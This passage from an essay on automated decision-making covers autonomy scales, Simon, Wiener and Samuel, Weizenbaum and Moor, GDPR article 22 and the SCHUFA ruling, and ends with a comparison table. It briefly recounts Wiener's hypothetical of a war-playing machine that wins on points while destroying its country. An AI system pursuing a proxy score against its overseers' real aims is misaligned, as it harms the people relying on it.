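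Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objected in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a single scale makes people assume that more automation must mean less human control. He proposed measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. SCOOT, which sets traffic signals from live measurements, partly supports him. It made thousands of decisions an hour, but engineers could restrict what it could change at each junction while it was running. The Airbus A320 was also highly automated, but its pilots could not override the automation's limits.

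Some critics complained that the levels don't help designers. Sheridan replied in his book that he and Verplank never intended them to. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic question, whether such models describe what operators do in complex systems.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies AI agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out tasks of many steps, by the user's role. The user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer, in order of increasing autonomy for the agent. An operator directs every step, an approver is consulted only about risky or blocked steps, and an observer can only watch or press an emergency stop. At the middle level the person is the consultant and the program is in charge, which reverses the roles in MYCIN. The scale avoids the mixture of reporting and deciding in levels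 7 to 9 of the earlier scale, but it assumes that a user is present. General Motors left its Expert Operator running at weekends with nobody watching, so it had less supervision than the highest level describes.

### Programmed and nonprogrammed decisions

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon distinguished *programmed* from *nonprogrammed* decisions. This distinction concerns how hard a decision is, which has little to do with authority. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and has a definite procedure, such as when to reorder office supplies. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new, unstructured and important, such as whether a company should start operating in a country where it has no experience. Simon took the word "program" from computing but applied it to people as well, so a clerk who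 follows a manual makes programmed decisions. He regarded the two kinds as ends of a continuum.

If only nonprogrammed decisions count as real ones, thermostats, vending machines and autopilots make none. SCOOT makes none either, because it uses the same three calculations for each of its thousands of changes. Petrov's judgement that a report of five American missiles was a false alarm was almost entirely nonprogrammed. He had procedures, but none covered a new satellite system that appeared to be wrong.

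Expert systems fall somewhere in between. Before Digital had R1, planning the layout of a computer took an experienced employee. R1 did it with a long but definite procedure. By Simon's definition, the task became more programmed as soon as someone wrote the rules. This is a weakness in the test, because a machine's choice can fail to count as a decision just because someone worked out how to make a machine do the task.

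Another test is the number of possible outcomes. R1 could produce an enormous variety of plans, while a company deciding whether to enter a new country may have only two options. By this test, R1 had wide discretion even though its task was fairly programmed. Simon's test is better for identifying where a machine is likely to fail, because a procedure covers only the situations its designers had in mind. Most specialists in 1984 thought a human supervisor was far better than a computer at finding the best course in nonroutine circumstances, according to Sheridan and Hennessy. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of stating the goals and equations for such circumstances.

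Simon expected computers to take over much of the work of making nonprogrammed decisions too. He had helped to write programs that searched for solutions using rules of thumb.

Simon also divided decision-making into three phases: intelligence (noticing that something needs a decision), design (working out possible actions) and choice. He thought executives spent far more time on the first two than on choosing. When JESQ ran in advisory mode, it detected a shortage of queue space and worked out a remedy, and the operator pressed a key. An operator who pressed U-DO without checking the queue had the final say but had done almost none of what Simon meant by decision-making.

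### Wiener and Samuel on where a choice comes from

In May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. He rejected the common view that a machine can do nothing its makers don't understand. His evidence included a program by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel that had learned to play draughts better than Samuel did.

Samuel's program judged a position by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight:

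score = *w*₁ × *f*₁ + *w*₂ × *f*₂ + …

Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored a position using weighted features, such as how many more moves it had available than its opponent. It compared the score of the current position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. If the position turned out better than its first score had suggested, the program raised the weights of the features that had counted in its favour and lowered those that had counted against it. Samuel reported in 1959 that the program could learn to beat him after eight or ten hours of play. He had supplied the features and the rule for changing the weights, but he had not chosen the final weights.

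Wiener's main argument was that even if people could in principle understand anything a machine does, understanding it could take them much longer than the machine takes to act. Their criticism would then arrive too late to be of use. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and not a "colorful imitation of it". He imagined a machine that had learned to conduct a war by playing games scored in points. If the points did not reflect what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

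Samuel replied in *Science* that September, arguing that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or are derived from the programmer's intentions by the programmer's rules. He accepted that programs might one day change their own rules or design better machines, but only after someone had instructed them how.

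Samuel's view implies that no system built before 1990 made a decision of its own. That fits a vending machine well, and courts similarly looked for the owner's decision behind a sale. It also fits the judge's remark in the State Farm case that a computer's failure to think like a man is man's fault. It is less convincing for SCOOT. Its programmers intended the signals to reduce queues, but no one intended a particular light in Glasgow to change four seconds early on a particular morning. MYCIN could likewise reach a recommendation by combining rules from different specialists in a way none of them had considered.

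Samuel could reply that the same is true of any general instruction. A manager who tells staff to give refunds for faulty goods doesn't foresee every refund, but the policy is still the manager's. This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the staff make no decisions, since they have to determine which goods are faulty.

Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel was concerned with where a machine's purposes come from, and Wiener with whether anyone can correct the machine in time, which could be a problem even if every purpose came from a person. Designers had set the entire purpose of the device that feathered the wrong propeller near Los Angeles. Samuel would have called its action a malfunction, but the crew still didn't work out in time what it had done.

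Wiener's test can also give different results for the same machine. If an autopilot fails, the pilot may have minutes to notice in cruise but only seconds just above a runway.

### Weizenbaum and Moor on what computers should decide

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do certain tasks, even if they can. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy.

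Weizenbaum distinguished *deciding*, which a computer can do by calculation, from *choosing*, which takes judgement. He thought judgement comes from living a human life, with a body, a family and a culture, and that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he argued that people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom, such as those of a judge or a therapist. He also opposed uses whose side effects were irreversible and hard to foresee.

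On Weizenbaum's account, a computer can make decisions without ever making a choice. A thermostat and a refinery computer are acceptable because their tasks don't require wisdom. The decision to fire on Iran Air Flight 655 required wisdom, so his argument would rule out giving it to Aegis even if Aegis had identified aircraft better than the crew did. MYCIN is a harder case because identifying bacteria is mostly technical, but deciding how aggressively to treat a dying patient isn't.

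In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor accepted that some of what computers do could be described as making decisions. He thought the important question was whether they made them competently, which people could judge as they would for a human expert, by examining the computer's record and how it justified its conclusions. MYCIN could be judged on both, through its blind comparison with specialists and its answers to WHY and HOW questions.

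Moor rejected some simpler limits, including a rule that computers should never make decisions people can't override. A nuclear plant, for example, could be less safe if a frightened operator were able to cancel its automatic shutdown. Moor's one firm exception was that computers should not decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. This exception follows fairly naturally from his test, because a record of success can show that a computer is good at achieving a goal only after someone has chosen the goal.

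Weizenbaum would not have been satisfied with a good record. His strongest objection is that a test of competence measures only what the testers know how to score. The MYCIN study scored the choice of drugs, but not how a doctor talks to a frightened family. The best argument for Moor's view is that the outside judges also rejected many of the specialists' prescriptions, so insisting on a human decision would sometimes have meant worse treatment.

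Moor's exception is also harder to apply than it looks, because technical programs contain values in the form of numbers. TRANSYT, for example, compares signal plans by adding the cost of delay to the cost of stops. Suppose that one plan causes 100 minutes of delay and 200 stops, and another causes 120 minutes and 100 stops. If a stop counts as a tenth of a minute, the totals are

100 + 20 = 120 and 120 + 10 = 130,

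so TRANSYT prefers the first plan. If a stop counts as half a minute, they are

100 + 100 = 200 and 120 + 50 = 170,

and it prefers the second. Engineers choose the figure, so TRANSYT does not set its own values in Moor's sense. But few drivers know that the figure exists, and an engineer who leaves it at its usual setting may not think of it as a choice about whose time matters. The same is true of the ratings for severity and disruption in Expert Operator.

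### The French law of 1978 and its descendants

France passed its data protection law on 6 January 1978, after a public outcry over SAFARI, a government plan to link files on citizens through a single identity number. Article 2 covered decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. A court could not base such a decision on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. A public authority or private company could use such processing, but not as the *sole* basis for its decision. Article 3 gave people the right to learn and challenge the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

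The stricter rule for courts is close to Weizenbaum's position because it barred judges from using automated profiles in their reasoning, however accurate the profiles were. Authorities and companies could use them as long as they also based the decision on something else.

Few of the systems from before 1990 would have fallen under article 2, because most dealt with things like infections or refineries rather than a person's behaviour or personality. American Express's Authorizer's Assistant comes closest, because judging whether a purchase looks right for a cardholder arguably means assessing how that person behaves. The system made a recommendation and a human authoriser made the decision, so it would probably have been legal as long as the authoriser considered something besides the recommendation.

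The European Union adopted a similar rule in a 1995 directive and then in article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The decision no longer has to involve an assessment of behaviour. There are three exceptions:

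- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- a law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

In the first and last cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Further restrictions apply to sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

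The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could have an employee approve everything the computer produces. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, addressed this in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement. Review by someone who has two seconds for each case and no other information would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

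### When a score is a decision

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another version of the loophole on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates and sells lenders scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the data and calculation, but it gave only an outline and said the rest was a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied a number and the lender decided whether to lend.

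The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Its main reason was that the applicant otherwise couldn't get an explanation from either company. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would have that duty but wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

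The ruling didn't settle how strong the reliance must be. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance. Suppose a lender refuses 95 of 100 applicants with poor scores. If it would have refused the same 95 after looking at their income and debts, the score made no difference. If it would otherwise have lent to 60 of the 100, the score caused at least 55 refusals. Telling these cases apart would require examining applicants whose scores conflict with their other records.

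In February 2025, the same court ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. In the 1970s, MYCIN's developers had wanted to provide a similar explanation, but to the doctor making the decision, not the patient.

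### The systems compared

The table applies the tests to the main systems. The levels are approximate because the 1978 scale was meant for single steps. The last column is filled in as if each system ran in the EU today.

| System | Level (1978) | Task in Simon's terms | Time to stop or correct it (Wiener) | Evidence of competence (Moor) | Decision under article 22? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | 8 | Programmed | None before the sale | Good, except with false coins | No |
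| Refinery computer that resets set points | 7 or 8 | Programmed | Minutes to hours | Favourable reports, few figures | No |
| Flight director | 4 | Programmed | The pilot acts first | Good, in the right mode | No |
| Autopilot | 7 or 8 | Programmed | Minutes in cruise, seconds near the ground | Good in normal flight | No |
| TRANSYT | 4 | Programmed | An engineer acts first | Speeds up about 16% in Glasgow | No |
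| SCOOT | 8 | Programmed | Seconds for one change, minutes for a trend | About 12% less delay | No |
| Conflict alert | 1 | Programmed warning, less programmed response | The controller acts first | Many false alarms | No |
| TCAS II | 4 | Programmed | About five seconds | Early versions gave many false alarms | No |
| MYCIN | 3 or 4 | In between | The doctor acts first | Equal to specialists in ten cases | Yes, if doctors relied on it heavily |
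| Infusion controller | 7 or 8 | Programmed | Minutes | Each new reading gives a check | Probably |
| JESQ, advisory mode | 5 | In between | The operator acts first | Promising tests, no formal evaluation | No |
| JESQ, authorised mode | 7 | In between | Little before a command, but most are reversible | As above | No |
| R1 | 4 | In between | The supervisor acts first | Poor at first, later 95–98% accurate | No |
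| Authorizer's Assistant | 4 or 5 | In between | While the customer waits | Unclear | Yes, if authorisers relied on it heavily |

The table has no column for Samuel's test because, by that test, the decision in every row belonged to the people who wrote or set up the program. The test can help assign responsibility, but it can't show which systems need closer supervision. Most systems in the table would also pass Weizenbaum's test, with doubts about MYCIN and perhaps the Authorizer's Assistant.

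Systems with more authority to act often had less discretion over what to do. An infusion controller gave a patient drugs without human approval, but it could only speed up or slow down a pump. MYCIN chose among far more treatments but could not give any of them. Someone who ranks the two by authority will be more concerned about the infusion controller, while someone who ranks them by discretion will be more concerned about MYCIN.

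The levels can also give a different result from Wiener's test. TCAS II is at level 4 because the pilot moves the controls, but has only seconds to respond. A refinery computer that resets a temperature is at level 7 or 8, but an operator may have an hour to notice a bad setting and change it back. In these two cases, the person has more opportunity to exercise judgement over the executive system than over the advisory one.

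Article 22 excludes most of the systems in the table for a different reason. Their outputs don't concern an identifiable person. A wrong instruction from TCAS II could kill hundreds of people without being a decision about any of them in this sense. But State Farm's computer would probably be covered, since reinstating a policy has legal effects for the policyholder.

The tests differ most on credit scores. A score is a number sent to a lender and doesn't propose an action, so on the 1978 scale it ranks at the bottom with conflict alert. Under the SCHUFA ruling it can be a decision, but it can stop being one without any change to SCHUFA's program if lenders begin to give more weight to other evidence. Whether SCHUFA has made a decision about an applicant depends on how a lender's staff use the score. The applicant usually can't see how they use it, and SCHUFA may not know.
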